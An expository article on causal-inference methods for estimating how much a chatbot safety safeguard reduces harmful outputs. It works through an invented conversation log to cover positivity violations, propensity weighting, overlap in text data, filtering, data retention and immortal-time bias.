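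The law may be why a region has no conversations to compare with. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) lists the illegality of a treatment as a cause of structural positivity violations, alongside medical contraindications. If one country requires the safeguard, the company can't lawfully produce conversations without it there. A regional limit is less of a problem when it makes the safeguard available without requiring it. Churilov and colleagues describe mobile stroke units, which are ambulances equipped to diagnose and treat strokes. Every patient outside a unit's operating radius gets a standard ambulance, but some patients inside it get one and some get the other, so researchers can compare the two only inside the radius.

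When a rule applies the measure above a risk-score cut-off or after a launch date, an analyst may still be able to compare conversations just on either side of the cut-off. This assumes that harm would have changed smoothly there without the measure, an assumption that would not be needed if positivity held.

### Recording the whole rule can remove the comparison

A company can deal with confounding by recording every input to its own rule. But Rafieian points out in *A Matrix Completion Solution to the Problem of Ignoring the Ignorability Assumption* that digital platforms with this advantage often lack overlap, because their algorithms use little or no randomness.

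A rule based on a risk score $R$ shows why. Suppose the safeguard is on whenever $R$ is at least 0.8. Among conversations with the same score, guarded status is then a constant, and a constant is unrelated to anything, including the potential outcomes. Exchangeability therefore holds automatically, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes for threshold rules in general. The propensity score, however, is

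$$P(A = 1 \mid R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \ge 0.8, \\ 0 & \text{if } R < 0.8. \end{cases}$$

No guarded conversation ever has the same score as an unguarded one, so we can't compare the two at the same score, even though exchangeability guarantees that such a comparison would be fair.

Many rules are deterministic for some conversations only. Rafieian splits the average effect accordingly:

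$$\tau = \alpha_r \tau_r + \alpha_1 \tau_1 + \alpha_0 \tau_0.$$

Here $\alpha_r$ is the share of cases that could be either treated or untreated, $\alpha_1$ the share that always get the treatment and $\alpha_0$ the share that never do, and each $\tau$ is the average effect in that group. The data identify only $\tau_r$. In the chatbot log, $\alpha_r$ is 90% and $\tau_r$ is −1.04 percentage points. The sensitive teen conversations make up the other 10%, and their $\tau_1$ is unknown because the log would be the same whatever its value. If the safeguard halves harm there too, from 10% to 5%, then $\tau_1$ is −5 points and the overall average effect is −1.44 points. If it does nothing for these teenagers, the overall average effect is −0.94 points.

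Better estimation methods don't help. In one of Rafieian's simulations, with 100,000 observations, the treatment has an effect of 2 in the half of cases where it is assigned partly by chance, 8 in the quarter that always get it and 1 in the quarter that never do. The true average is 3.25. A machine learning method gave 2.01 and propensity score weighting gave 1.99, even though both used the exact propensity scores. Both results are close to the effect in the half assigned partly by chance, so they are wrong as estimates of the average for all cases.

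We should expect gaps like this because platforms tend to target an intervention at the people they expect it to work best for. For example, a safeguard might always cover the riskiest conversations, where there is the most harm to prevent. Rafieian proves that the error can be any size when the outcome has no limits, but a harmful-output rate must stay between 0% and 100%, so some effects are impossible.

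If the log omits some of the rule's inputs, it can hide the problem. Of the 20,000 sensitive conversations with adults, 16,000 (80%) were guarded. The estimates so far assume that which ones were guarded depended on chance or something else unrelated to harm. Suppose instead that the detector switches the safeguard on when the wording is explicit, and that the log doesn't record the wording. Each conversation was then certain to be guarded or certain not to be, and the 80% is the share with explicit wording.

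The overlap looks good in this log, but the 4% harmful-output rate with the safeguard comes from explicit messages and the 8% rate without it comes from milder ones. If explicit messages lead to more harm, the 16,000 guarded conversations would have had a rate above 8% without the safeguard. The safeguard would then be more effective than it looks, but the log doesn't contain enough information to estimate by how much. Recording the wording would restore exchangeability, but it would also split the conversations into explicit ones that always have the safeguard and milder ones that never do.

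A deterministic rule can leave treated and untreated units comparable. *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (2021) constructs a population in which every unit's treatment is fixed in advance, yet the propensity score is one half. The groups are comparable only because exactly half of the units with each potential outcome get the treatment. The paper describes this balance as resting on a knife edge and recommends scepticism about deterministic rules in applied work.

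Churilov and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off for medical researchers, who may destroy the overlap by adjusting for an important confounder or bias the result by leaving it out. If the recorded inputs fully determine who is guarded and all of them affect harm, no adjustment set avoids both problems. The analyst then needs some variation in guarded status that doesn't depend on anything that affects harm, such as a random rollout provides.

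### Which questions can the log still answer?

An empty cell rules out some questions and not others. Zivich and colleagues state the condition in terms of a plan $g$, which sets the status for each group. To work out what would happen under the plan, we need

$$P(A = g(z) \mid Z = z) > 0$$

for every group $z$ in the target population. In other words, each group needs a chance of the status that the plan would give it, and no other.

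The earlier estimate of a 0.44 percentage point fall from extending the safeguard to the 63,000 unguarded conversations meets this condition. None of those conversations are sensitive teen conversations, so the empty cell doesn't affect the estimate.

We can't identify the effect of withdrawing the safeguard from all 37,000 guarded conversations. The log shows the effect for 27,000 of them, but the other 10,000 are the sensitive teen conversations, and we don't know how many of those would be harmful with the safeguard off.

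The same reasoning applies to plans for the whole log.

| Plan | Harmful conversations out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Keep the present rule | 1,718 |
| Guard every conversation | 1,440 |
| Guard only sensitive teen conversations | 2,380 |
| Guard no conversations | 1,880, plus an unknown number among sensitive teen conversations |

The company can therefore calculate that dropping the safeguard everywhere except where it is now compulsory would lead to 662 more harmful conversations than the present rule.

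A plan can also change a conversation's chance of being guarded instead of setting it to a fixed value. If the company doubled the odds of being guarded in every group, the sensitive teen conversations would stay as they are, since they are already certain to be guarded, and about 84 fewer conversations would be harmful in the other groups. Estimating the effect of such a plan never requires the missing comparison, but the estimate is useful only if the company would consider the change. Zivich and colleagues note that if no group contains both guarded and unguarded conversations, as under a rule based only on a risk score, the data identify only the outcome under the present rule.

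Even if the company would never leave these teenagers unguarded, it needs to know the missing number, which is how often their sensitive conversations would be harmful without the safeguard. With the safeguard on, 5% of them are still harmful. If the rate would otherwise be 10%, the safeguard is preventing a lot of harm, but if it would be 5% anyway, the company needs to find something better.

### What causal diagrams take for granted

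The causal diagram for the chatbot does not show the empty cell. Its arrows from topic and account type to the safeguard mean only that these features affect which conversations are guarded. The arrows are the same whether the company always guards sensitive teen conversations or guards them slightly more often than others. An analyst who applied only the back-door criterion would conclude that adjusting for topic and account type was enough.

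The do-calculus, a set of three rules developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the related ID algorithm can derive a formula for an effect from a causal diagram. But their guarantees usually assume that every combination of values of the recorded variables has some chance of occurring.

*Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) shows what can go wrong when some combinations of treatments never occur. In its example, a hidden coin toss sets two treatments to the same value. In a chatbot, these could be a filter and a model switch that a single setting always turns on or off together. Each treatment affects a different outcome, and another hidden variable affects both outcomes. Given a causal diagram of this setup, the standard algorithms report that the effect of any combination of treatments is identifiable. But the formula for the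 effect of the model switch without the filter requires records of that combination, and there are none.

Kivva and colleagues then construct two models that fit the diagram and generate the same data, so no amount of that data could show which model is right. If someone turned on only the switch, the two outcomes would match with probability 4/9 in one model and 5/9 in the other. (The paper gives these figures as the probability that both outcomes are 0, but that probability is half as large.)

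Assignment rules often cause this problem. In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) study variables that are fully determined by others, such as the legal driving age, which is determined by the country. They show that such a variable can violate the positivity conditions that identification algorithms need. For example, with a single recorded confounder $Z$, the effect of $A$ is identifiable if $P(A \mid Z) > 0$ for every value of $A$, which is impossible if $Z$ alone determines $A$.

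Knowing that a variable follows a fixed rule can also help. In another of their examples, a hidden variable makes an effect unidentifiable until the analyst learns that the variable is a function of recorded ones. So a company that stored all the inputs to a risk score, but not the score itself, can adjust for the inputs instead. The example still assumes positivity, so this addresses only confounding.

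An analyst can sometimes choose a formula that avoids the empty cell. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, show that each identification formula has its own positivity condition, and that one valid adjustment set can meet its condition when another does not. Suppose a detector flags messages that seem to be on a sensitive topic, and the company guards every flagged conversation and no others. The diagram contains the back-door path

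$$A \leftarrow \text{flag} \leftarrow \text{topic} \to Y.$$

Adjusting for either the flag or the topic blocks this path. But adjusting for the flag leaves nothing to compare, because the flag determines whether a conversation is guarded. Adjusting for the topic does allow a comparison if human graders label the true topic and the detector misses some sensitive conversations and flags some everyday ones by mistake. Each topic will then contain both guarded and unguarded conversations.

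The detector's mistakes then determine which conversations get the safeguard as if at random, provided the mistakes are unrelated to harm among conversations on the same topic. That may well be false. If the detector tends to miss indirectly worded messages, and the default model also handles those messages badly, the unguarded conversations will have more harmful outputs even if the safeguard has no effect.

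## How can missing comparisons be detected?

The empty cell in the invented log is easy to spot because the table has only four rows. A real adjustment set may contain dozens of variables or the full text of a prompt, and nobody can look at every combination. Analysts instead examine how the company assigns the safeguard and look for signs in the data that guarded and unguarded conversations have too little in common.

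### Reading the code and counting conversations

The analyst starts with the assignment code, because the data alone can't show whether a violation is structural or practical. The analyst writes down the probability that a conversation is guarded under each branch of the rule. This will be 0 or 1 for most branches, and in between only if the code draws a random number or uses an input that the adjustment set leaves out. The analyst needs the version of the code that was running when the conversations took place, including any overrides for particular customers or countries.

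The log should then agree with the code. If the code appears to guard every sensitive teen conversation but the log contains 30 unguarded ones, the analyst has either missed an exception in the code or found a recording error. The analyst should find out which before using those 30 in an estimate.

The next step is to cross-tabulate guarded status against all the variables in the adjustment set together, because checking them one at a time can miss a gap. In the invented log, the safeguard covers 16% of everyday conversations and 87% of sensitive ones, and 28% of adults' conversations and 75% of teenagers'. Each of these four groups contains thousands of guarded and thousands of unguarded conversations. The gap appears only when the analyst crosses topic with account type.

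Full cross-tabulation soon becomes impractical as features are added. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) gives the example of a study of a social benefit programme that records seven features, such as age group and type of home. Their values form 4,320 combinations, so researchers would need at least 8,640 people to see each combination both with and without the benefit.

An algorithm called PoRT automates the search with regression trees, which repeatedly split the data into subgroups that differ as much as possible in the share receiving the treatment. PoRT first builds a tree for each variable alone, then one for each pair of variables that were not reported in the first round. By default, it reports any subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the sample and in which fewer than 5% or more than 95% of members received the treatment. On the chatbot log, it would report nothing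 in the first round and the sensitive teen conversations in the second.

PoRT's developers tried it on data from four published medical studies. It found two violations that the original researchers already knew about and ten other suspicious subgroups, seven of which had a plausible clinical explanation.

| Study | Patients | What PoRT found |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates after brain injury | 1,088 | Nine subgroups, including patients who had not yet had the treatment that normally comes first |
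| Kidneys from marginal donors | 4,833 | Recipients under 30, of whom only 3.1% received such a kidney |
| Machine storage of donor kidneys | 1,978 | Two subgroups, one of them from four hospitals that were slow to adopt the machines |
| Drugs given to elderly kidney recipients | 383 | None |

The first study looked at barbiturates, which doctors give as a last resort against high pressure inside the skull. Many patients in the data did not have high pressure when they were admitted. Removing the subgroups that looked like structural violations left only 173 of the 1,088 patients and changed the odds ratio for death from 2.2 (95% interval 1.1 to 4.6) to 1.9 (1.0 to 3.5). In the second study, removing the recipients under 30 did not change the estimated effect.

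PoRT's thresholds can hide violations. Of the brain injury patients without high pressure, 5.1% received barbiturates, so the first round narrowly missed this group, and PoRT flagged it only in combination with other variables. In the third study, the original researchers had excluded patients under 45 because they were unlikely to be offered the kidneys being studied. PoRT did not flag this group, which made up less than 5% of the sample. In a log of 100,000 conversations, PoRT's default would exclude any subgroup smaller than 5,000. Analysts with that much data can set a lower size limit, although they will then get more false alarms to check against the code.

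### Propensity scores and weights

Another way to handle many variables is to reduce them to the propensity score and plot its distribution separately for guarded and unguarded conversations. The invented log has only four scores, so a table can replace the plot.

| Propensity score | Group | Guarded | Unguarded | Weight of each unguarded conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Everyday, adult | 6,000 | 54,000 | 1.11 |
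| 0.5 | Everyday, teen | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 0.8 | Sensitive, adult | 16,000 | 4,000 | 5 |
| 1.0 | Sensitive, teen | 10,000 | 0 | undefined |

A plot of the scores would show 27% of the guarded conversations at a score of 1, with no unguarded conversations at that score. The plot reveals this gap only if the model that produces the scores is flexible enough. A logistic regression that includes topic and account type but not their combination would give the sensitive teen conversations a score of about 0.98. It would predict roughly 220 unguarded conversations in a group that has none, and the plot would make a comparison look difficult rather than impossible.

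The last column of the table shows inverse-probability weights. Each unguarded conversation gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being unguarded, so that it also represents similar conversations that the company guarded. For example, one in five sensitive adult conversations is unguarded, so each unguarded one counts five times. Weighting the harmful outputs in the three comparable groups this way gives 1,880 out of 90,000, the same 2.09% as the standardisation formula.

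Very large weights are a warning that a few conversations stand in for many. The unguarded weights should also add up to the size of the target population, here 100,000, but they add up to only 90,000. The shortfall of 10,000 is the size of the empty cell. Researchers often use a rescaled version of this check, in which they multiply each weight by the overall share of conversations with the same status, guarded or unguarded. Hofstede notes that these "stabilised" weights should average close to 1. In the full log they average 0.94.

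The effective sample size expresses the cost of uneven weights as a number of conversations:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of conversations. For the 63,000 unguarded conversations, the weights add up to 90,000 and their squares to about 186,700, so the effective sample size is about 43,400. The 27,000 guarded conversations in the same three groups have an effective sample size of only about 12,600, because each guarded everyday conversation with an adult has a weight of 10.

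These figures are somewhat too high because the formula assumes that the outcome varies equally in every group, as Hofstede explains. In the chatbot log, most of the harmful outputs come from sensitive conversations, which also have the largest unguarded weights. A random sample of about 21,500 unguarded conversations would measure the harmful-output rate as precisely as the 63,000 in the log, so the usual formula gives a figure twice as large as it should be for this outcome.

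If only 20 of the 20,000 sensitive adult conversations were unguarded, each would have a weight of 1,000, and the effective sample size of all 59,020 unguarded conversations would fall to about 400. Each harmful output among the 20 would raise the estimated unguarded rate by 1.1 percentage points. If the true rate in this group is still 8%, there is a 19% chance that none of the 20 would be harmful. In that case, the estimated unguarded rate would be 0.31% instead of 2.09%, and the safeguard would appear to triple the rate of harm.

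Analysts often cap large weights to make the estimate steadier. Capping these at 100 would do that, but the 20 conversations would then represent only 2,000 others like them instead of 20,000. The estimated unguarded rate would average about 0.61%, still well below the guarded rate of 1.04%, so a safeguard that halves harm would usually appear to increase it. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, found a similar problem in simulated patients whose treatment could change at each visit. Even minor near-violations of positivity made the weighted estimates unstable, and aggressive capping added bias.

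If the last 20 unguarded conversations disappeared as well, the effective sample size would rise from 400 to about 56,500. The sensitive adult group would have no unguarded conversations left to receive a large weight, and the remaining weights would all be 1.11 or 2. The check therefore gives its most reassuring result once the comparison has become impossible. Hofstede describes the extreme case, in which guarded and unguarded cases have nothing in common. A correct model then gives every case a probability of 1 for the status it actually had, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size can equal the full sample size. An analyst should trust a large value only after checking that the weights add up to the right total.

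### Simulating the bias

These checks show whether an estimate rests on few conversations, but not how far off it is likely to be. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, warn that sparse data can bias an estimate without making it look less precise. They recommend a simulation called the parametric bootstrap, which Wang, Petersen and colleagues (2006) introduced for weighted estimates in *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator*. For a chatbot log, it would work as follows.

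1. Fit one model that predicts harm from guarded status and the adjustment set, and another that predicts guarded status from the adjustment set.
2. Treat both models as the truth. The safeguard's effect in this artificial world follows directly from the first model.
3. Generate many artificial logs of the same size as the real one. Wang and colleagues used 3,000.
4. Apply the weighting method to each artificial log, estimating the propensity scores afresh each time.
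5. Compare the average result with the known effect. The difference is the estimated bias.

Most of this bias must come from sparse or missing comparisons, because the artificial world has no unrecorded confounders and the analyst uses the correct propensity score model.

Wang and colleagues tried this on data from HIV patients in San Francisco. They first estimated whether organising pills in a box helped patients take their medication. Weighting gave an estimated improvement of about 4 percentage points, and the bootstrap estimate of the bias was only 1% of the effect. They then compared drugs taken once a day with drugs taken more often. Weighting gave an estimated improvement of 2.9 points, while two other methods gave 0.1 points, and the bootstrap estimate of the bias was nearly 850%.

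That percentage is so large partly because the effect in the artificial world was almost zero. The bias was about 1 percentage point, roughly a third of the gap between the methods. The weighted estimate also had a standard error of 6.5 points, so chance could easily explain the rest. It is better to report the bias in the units of the outcome than as a percentage of a small effect.

The bootstrap's results depend on its models, and the model of harm has no data to learn from in a structurally empty cell. Suppose it predicts that sensitive teen conversations would have a harmful-output rate of 10% without the safeguard. The true unguarded rate in the artificial world would then be 2.88%, weighting would give about 2.09%, and the bootstrap would report a bias of 0.79 points. If the model predicted 5% instead, the reported bias would be 0.29 points. Either result is a useful warning, but the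 size of the reported bias depends on a prediction made without data.

### How often do researchers check?

Most of these checks take little time, yet many researchers don't report any. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of treatments that can change over time. Of these, 54 never mentioned positivity, 5 mentioned it without checking it, and 20 reported a check. Eleven of those 20 did not name the assumption they were checking. Only 25 of the 79 studies left out exchangeability.

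About two-fifths of the studies used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a treatment policy from records of past decisions. These studies were less likely than the others to mention the causal assumptions. Analyses of deployment logs may well have the same problem, since the people who do them are more likely to come from machine learning than from epidemiology. However, the review measured only what researchers reported, and some may have checked positivity without saying so.

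### When the adjustment set includes the prompt

Suppose the safeguard's detector reads the first message, and the analyst adjusts for the full text in case some detail of the wording is a confounder. A language model trained on the log might correctly predict from that text whether a new conversation is guarded 99.5% of the time. There would then be almost no guarded and unguarded conversations with text similar enough to compare.

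D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, make this precise. Many estimation methods need a stronger form of positivity called strict overlap, which requires the propensity score $e(X)$ to stay a fixed distance $\eta$ away from 0 and 1:

$$\eta \le e(X) \le 1 - \eta.$$

The best guess about a conversation's status is the more likely one, which is right with probability $e(X)$ or $1 - e(X)$, whichever is larger. Under strict overlap neither can exceed $1 - \eta$, so no classifier can be right more than $1 - \eta$ of the time. If a classifier is right 99.5% of the time, $\eta$ can be at most 0.005. This means that for some conversations the less likely status has a probability of 0.5% or less, and any of these conversations with that status get a weight of at least 200.

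A second result is that the share of conversations with scores between $c$ and $1 - c$ is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by $c$. If the error rate is 0.5%, at most 10% of conversations can have scores between 0.05 and 0.95, so an analyst who trimmed the log to that range would discard at least 90% of it.

Although high accuracy can reveal a positivity problem, lower accuracy doesn't prove that positivity holds. In the invented log, the best guess based on topic and account type is right only 85% of the time, but one conversation in ten has no counterpart.

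Text makes the problem worse because it contains so many features, and small differences add up. Imagine two equally large groups of conversations that differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features. With 100 features, the best classifier is right 84% of the time. With 1,000, it is right 99.9% of the time, even though the groups look similar on every single feature. D'Amour and colleagues prove the general version. If half the cases are treated and the features are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 within each group, strict overlap requires

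$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left|\mu_1^{(k)} - \mu_0^{(k)}\right| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4},$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $\mu_1^{(k)}$ and $\mu_0^{(k)}$ are the averages of feature $k$ in the treated and untreated groups. For $\eta = 0.1$, the average difference can be at most 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.03 with 10,000. Strongly correlated features relax the limit, because they partly repeat the same information.

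Overlap is still possible with long prompts, though. If a company guards a random 80% of the messages its detector flags and a random 10% of the rest, no classifier can predict which messages were guarded with more than 90% accuracy, however much text it uses. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the assignment depends on the features only through some summary of them, overlap in that summary guarantees overlap in all the features. This is another reason to start with the code, which shows whether the rule involves any randomness.

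### Keeping only the text that matters

Even when the rule involves no chance, some of the text may be safe to ignore. Suppose the detector flags a certain keyword and misses a common paraphrase, but messages containing either are equally likely to lead to harm. The choice of words can then be left out of the adjustment set, just as a randomly assigned rollout group can. Such information is hard to find in free text.

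Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a way to do this automatically. They study the effect of a property of a text, such as whether an email is polite, which the text itself completely determines. Their method starts by training a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with separate predictions for treated and untreated cases. Each text $X$ then has two numbers,

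$$\left(Q_0(X),\, Q_1(X)\right),$$

the expected outcome without and with the treatment. In a chatbot log, these would be the predicted probabilities of a harmful output with the safeguard off and on. The analyst then sets the text aside and estimates the propensity score from these two numbers alone. A final step combines the predictions and the new propensity scores into an estimate of the effect among treated cases.

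Two numbers can be enough because conversations that share them have the same expected outcome as each other, both with the safeguard and without it. Other differences in wording may help to predict which conversations are guarded, but they can't confound the comparison. This is true only if the text contains every common cause of the safeguard and harm. If the detector also uses the account's history, the predictions have to use it too.

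Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect, which was either 0 or 1. Across eight settings, the average error was between 0.002 and 0.114. A simpler method that used only the outcome predictions had errors between 0.076 and 0.563, although it did better in one setting. The new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, while the simpler method's almost never did. The new method's intervals are still too narrow to treat as 95% intervals.

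They also applied it to complaints consumers sent to a US financial regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days, but after adjustment, politeness appeared to raise the chance by 20 points. The reversal is plausible, but there was no experiment to check it against.

The method fails when the information that determines the treatment also predicts the outcome. This seriously limits its use for safeguards, because companies design detectors to pick out the messages most likely to lead to harm. If the rule guards every message above a set level of risk, and the language model predicts that risk well, the analyst can tell which messages were guarded from the two numbers as surely as from the full text. Gui and Veitch point out that the analyst can detect this failure because the new propensity scores will again be close to 0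 or 1.

That check depends on good predictions, which are hardest to make where comparisons are missing. In the invented log, a language model would have no unguarded sensitive teen conversations to learn from, so it might predict the 8% rate found in unguarded sensitive adult conversations. If it also missed the small difference between the two groups' guarded rates, 5% and 4%, it would predict the same two rates for both groups. Together the groups contain 26,000 guarded and 4,000 unguarded conversations, which gives a propensity score of 0.87. The overlap would look acceptable, even though all 4,000 unguarded conversations are with adults.

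## What do the logs leave out once a safeguard acts?

The log may record guarded and unguarded conversations differently, even when good overlap provides both kinds to compare. A safeguard can remove answers, change which conversations the company stores and send users elsewhere.

The 20,000 sensitive conversations with adults in the invented log are useful for studying this question because they have adequate overlap. Of the 16,000 guarded conversations, 640 (4%) were harmful, compared with 320 (8%) of the 4,000 unguarded ones. We still assume that guarded status is unrelated to the potential outcomes within this group, which rules out confounding.

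### Answers that the safeguard blocked

Suppose the safeguard includes a filter that blocked 5,000 of the 16,000 guarded conversations before the user got an answer. A blocked conversation has no harmful output, so all 640 harmful conversations are among the 11,000 answered ones. They make up 4% of all guarded conversations but 5.8% of the answered ones. An analyst who drops the blocked conversations as missing data would report a reduction of 2.2 percentage points instead of 4.

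The 5.8% is a correct figure for the answered conversations, but it isn't comparable with the 8%. Let $B$ stand for blocking and $R$ for how risky the request is. The diagram then contains the path

$$A \to B \leftarrow R \to Y.$$

Keeping only answered conversations conditions on the collider $B$, which opens this path. The guarded group then contains only requests that passed the filter, while the unguarded group still contains every kind of request.

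At the unguarded rate of 8%, 1,280 of the 16,000 conversations would have been harmful. Perhaps the filter blocked 640 of these, and the other 640 were harmful anyway. The safer model would then have prevented no harm in the answered conversations, even though their harm rate of 5.8% is below 8%. Or perhaps none of the blocked conversations would have been harmful, and the safer model halved the number of harmful ones among the rest. The log would be the same in both cases, so it identifies the safeguard's total effect but not how much of it is due to the filter.

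If the filter never causes harm, the 640 conversations that were harmful with it would also have been harmful without it. That leaves at most 640 harmful conversations that the filter could have prevented, so at least 4,360 of its 5,000 blocks stopped conversations that would have been harmless.

This is an instance of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). We learn whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. The company could tell from its records how a stricter lending rule would have done, because they covered every loan that such a rule would refuse, but not how a more generous rule would have done, because applicants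 who were turned down had no loan to repay or default on.

Filters work the same way. The log contains the answers that a stricter filter would have removed. But if a looser filter would let through 500 of the blocked conversations, the number of harmful outputs could rise by anywhere from 0 to 500.

A company might also want to know what the safer model achieves without the filter. This is a controlled direct effect,

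$$E[Y^{a=1,\,b=0}] - E[Y^{a=0,\,b=0}],$$

the effect of the safeguard if nothing were ever blocked. Bronner and Dimmery, in *A statistical framework for analyzing the effects of content moderation and toxicity*, estimate effects of this type for a Swiss news site that rejects some readers' comments before publication. They had the rejected comments as well as the published ones, but readers can only respond to comments they see.

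Identifying such an effect requires a further assumption, which Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014) set out in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*. Among conversations with the same guarded status and the same $Z$, blocking must also be unrelated to the potential outcomes. A filter that picks out risky requests violates this assumption unless $Z$ includes whatever the filter reacts to. But if $Z$ includes the filter's score, and the filter blocks everything above a cut-off, the logs contain no answered conversations above the cut-off to learn from.

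The logs leave out the answer that the safeguard blocked. If a filter reads answers, the company can store the blocked text and have people grade it, because the model has already written it. But a filter that reads requests acts before the model has written anything, so the company would have to generate an answer to grade without showing it to the user.

### Conversations that the company did not keep

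Companies also delete data, and often keep suspicious conversations longer than others. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes chats that consumers delete from its storage within 30 days, but may keep chats flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day limit for business customers who previously had no data stored and want to use Anthropic's most capable models. After that, Anthropic keeps only flagged conversations and those it must keep by law. An analyst who looks back after six months would have a very unrepresentative sample.

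Let $S$ indicate whether a conversation is still stored. If both the safeguard $A$ and harmful output $Y$ make a flag more likely, the diagram contains $A \to S \leftarrow Y$, and analysing only the stored conversations conditions on the collider $S$. The size of any resulting bias depends on what raises a flag.

| What the company keeps | Guarded: harmful / harmless | Unguarded: harmful / harmless | Harmful share | Odds ratio |
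|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 640 / 15,360 | 320 / 3,680 | 4.0% vs 8.0% | 0.48 |
| 90% of harmful, 10% of harmless | 576 / 1,536 | 288 / 368 | 27.3% vs 43.9% | 0.48 |
| The same, but 30% of harmless guarded ones | 576 / 4,608 | 288 / 368 | 11.1% vs 43.9% | 0.16 |

In the second row, flags depend only on harm. The rates are far too high, and the difference between them is 17 points instead of 4. But the odds ratio (the odds of harm with the safeguard divided by the odds without it) is still correct, because the selection changes both odds by the same factor. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies.

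In the third row, the safeguard's own interventions also raise flags, so more harmless guarded conversations stay in storage and the odds ratio falls to 0.16. Under these rules, even a safeguard with no effect would have an odds ratio of 0.33 and would seem to cut the odds of harm by two-thirds.

The same thing can happen when a company stores everything but grades only part of it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors call this verification bias, which arises when only the patients they select for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. Frauen and colleagues add that annotators may be less likely to rate very difficult or long examples.

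To fix this, the company should keep a random sample of the unflagged conversations and record the sampling probability. If it keeps 5% of them, each sampled conversation counts as 20 in the analysis. People then need to grade the sample as carefully as the flagged conversations.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports the results of such a sample. A language model labelled conversations on GitHub, a platform for software developers, as toxic or non-toxic, and an automated validator flagged labels that were likely to be wrong. People then checked a random 5,000 of the 122,883 unflagged conversations. Of the 4,800 that the model had labelled non-toxic, 4 were toxic, a rate of 0.083% (95% interval 0.023% to 0.213%). This suggests that the whole unflagged set contains about 100 missed toxic conversations, though there could be as few as 30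 or as many as 260. The estimate is precise enough to show that few of the unflagged conversations labelled non-toxic are toxic. Comparing two groups would take a much larger sample, because four cases are too few to show whether a safeguard halves the rate.

### Counting from the moment the safeguard triggers

A log may record when the safeguard triggered but not where it was switched on. An analyst may then count a conversation as guarded if the safeguard ever triggered, which creates the immortal time described in the first section.

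Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain the problem with a study of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Scientists have to live long enough to win, so anyone who dies soon after publishing a discovery counts as a non-winner. In the chatbot log, let $Y_1$ be harm in the first few answers, $A_2$ whether the safeguard has triggered by a later point, and $Y_2$ whether the conversation has had a harmful output by its end. The bias comes from the path

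$$A_2 \leftarrow Y_1 \to Y_2.$$

Early harm is a confounder here because it can end the conversation before the safeguard triggers.

Suppose there are 10,000 conversations and a safeguard that has no effect on the answers. Every answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, and a conversation ends at its first harmful answer or after ten answers. The safeguard triggers just before the sixth answer in a random half of the conversations that get that far. Three ways of counting would give these results on average.

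| Method | Guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations, by whether the safeguard ever triggered | 233 of 4,755 (4.9%) | 723 of 5,245 (13.8%) |
| Harmful answers, leaving out those before the trigger | 233 of 23,304 (1.0%) | 723 of 48,539 (1.5%) |
| Harmful answers, counting those before the trigger as unguarded | 233 of 23,304 (1.0%) | 723 of 72,314 (1.0%) |

The first method makes a useless safeguard appear to prevent almost two-thirds of the harm. The second discards the immortal time, but the safeguard still seems to cut harm by a third, because all the conversations that failed early are still in the unguarded group, while the harmless early answers that should balance them are gone. Yang and colleagues warn about this problem.

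The third method gives the right answer here because the trigger is random. A real detector triggers because a message looks dangerous, so the answers that follow are riskier than average. The analyst would have to adjust for how dangerous the conversation looked at each point.

Restricting the analysis to conversations that lasted at least six answers creates a different bias if the safeguard can trigger earlier. An effective safeguard keeps some risky conversations free of harm long enough to be included, while similar unguarded ones fail and drop out. The remaining guarded conversations are then riskier than the remaining unguarded ones, so the safeguard looks worse than it is. Yang and colleagues note that this bias disappears if the treatment has no effect.

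Some questions compare plans that allow a delay, such as switching models within the first five messages versus never switching. At the first message, every conversation is compatible with both plans. Hansford and colleagues recommend making two copies of each conversation, one for each plan, and following each copy until the conversation departs from that copy's plan. The remaining copies then get extra weight to represent similar ones that are no longer followed. Harm before the switch counts under both plans, so neither gets an unfair advantage.

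These analyses require a log that records the safeguard setting when the conversation opened, the time of every trigger and the detector's score for every message. The setting matters most because it shows whether the log contains any unguarded conversations. If the detector was running in every conversation, there are none, and the conversations where it never triggered are guarded ones that looked safe.

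### Harm that the classifier misses

The analysis so far treats recorded harm as true harm. But a classifier usually records the harm, and its recall (the share of harmful outputs it catches) can change when the safeguard is on.

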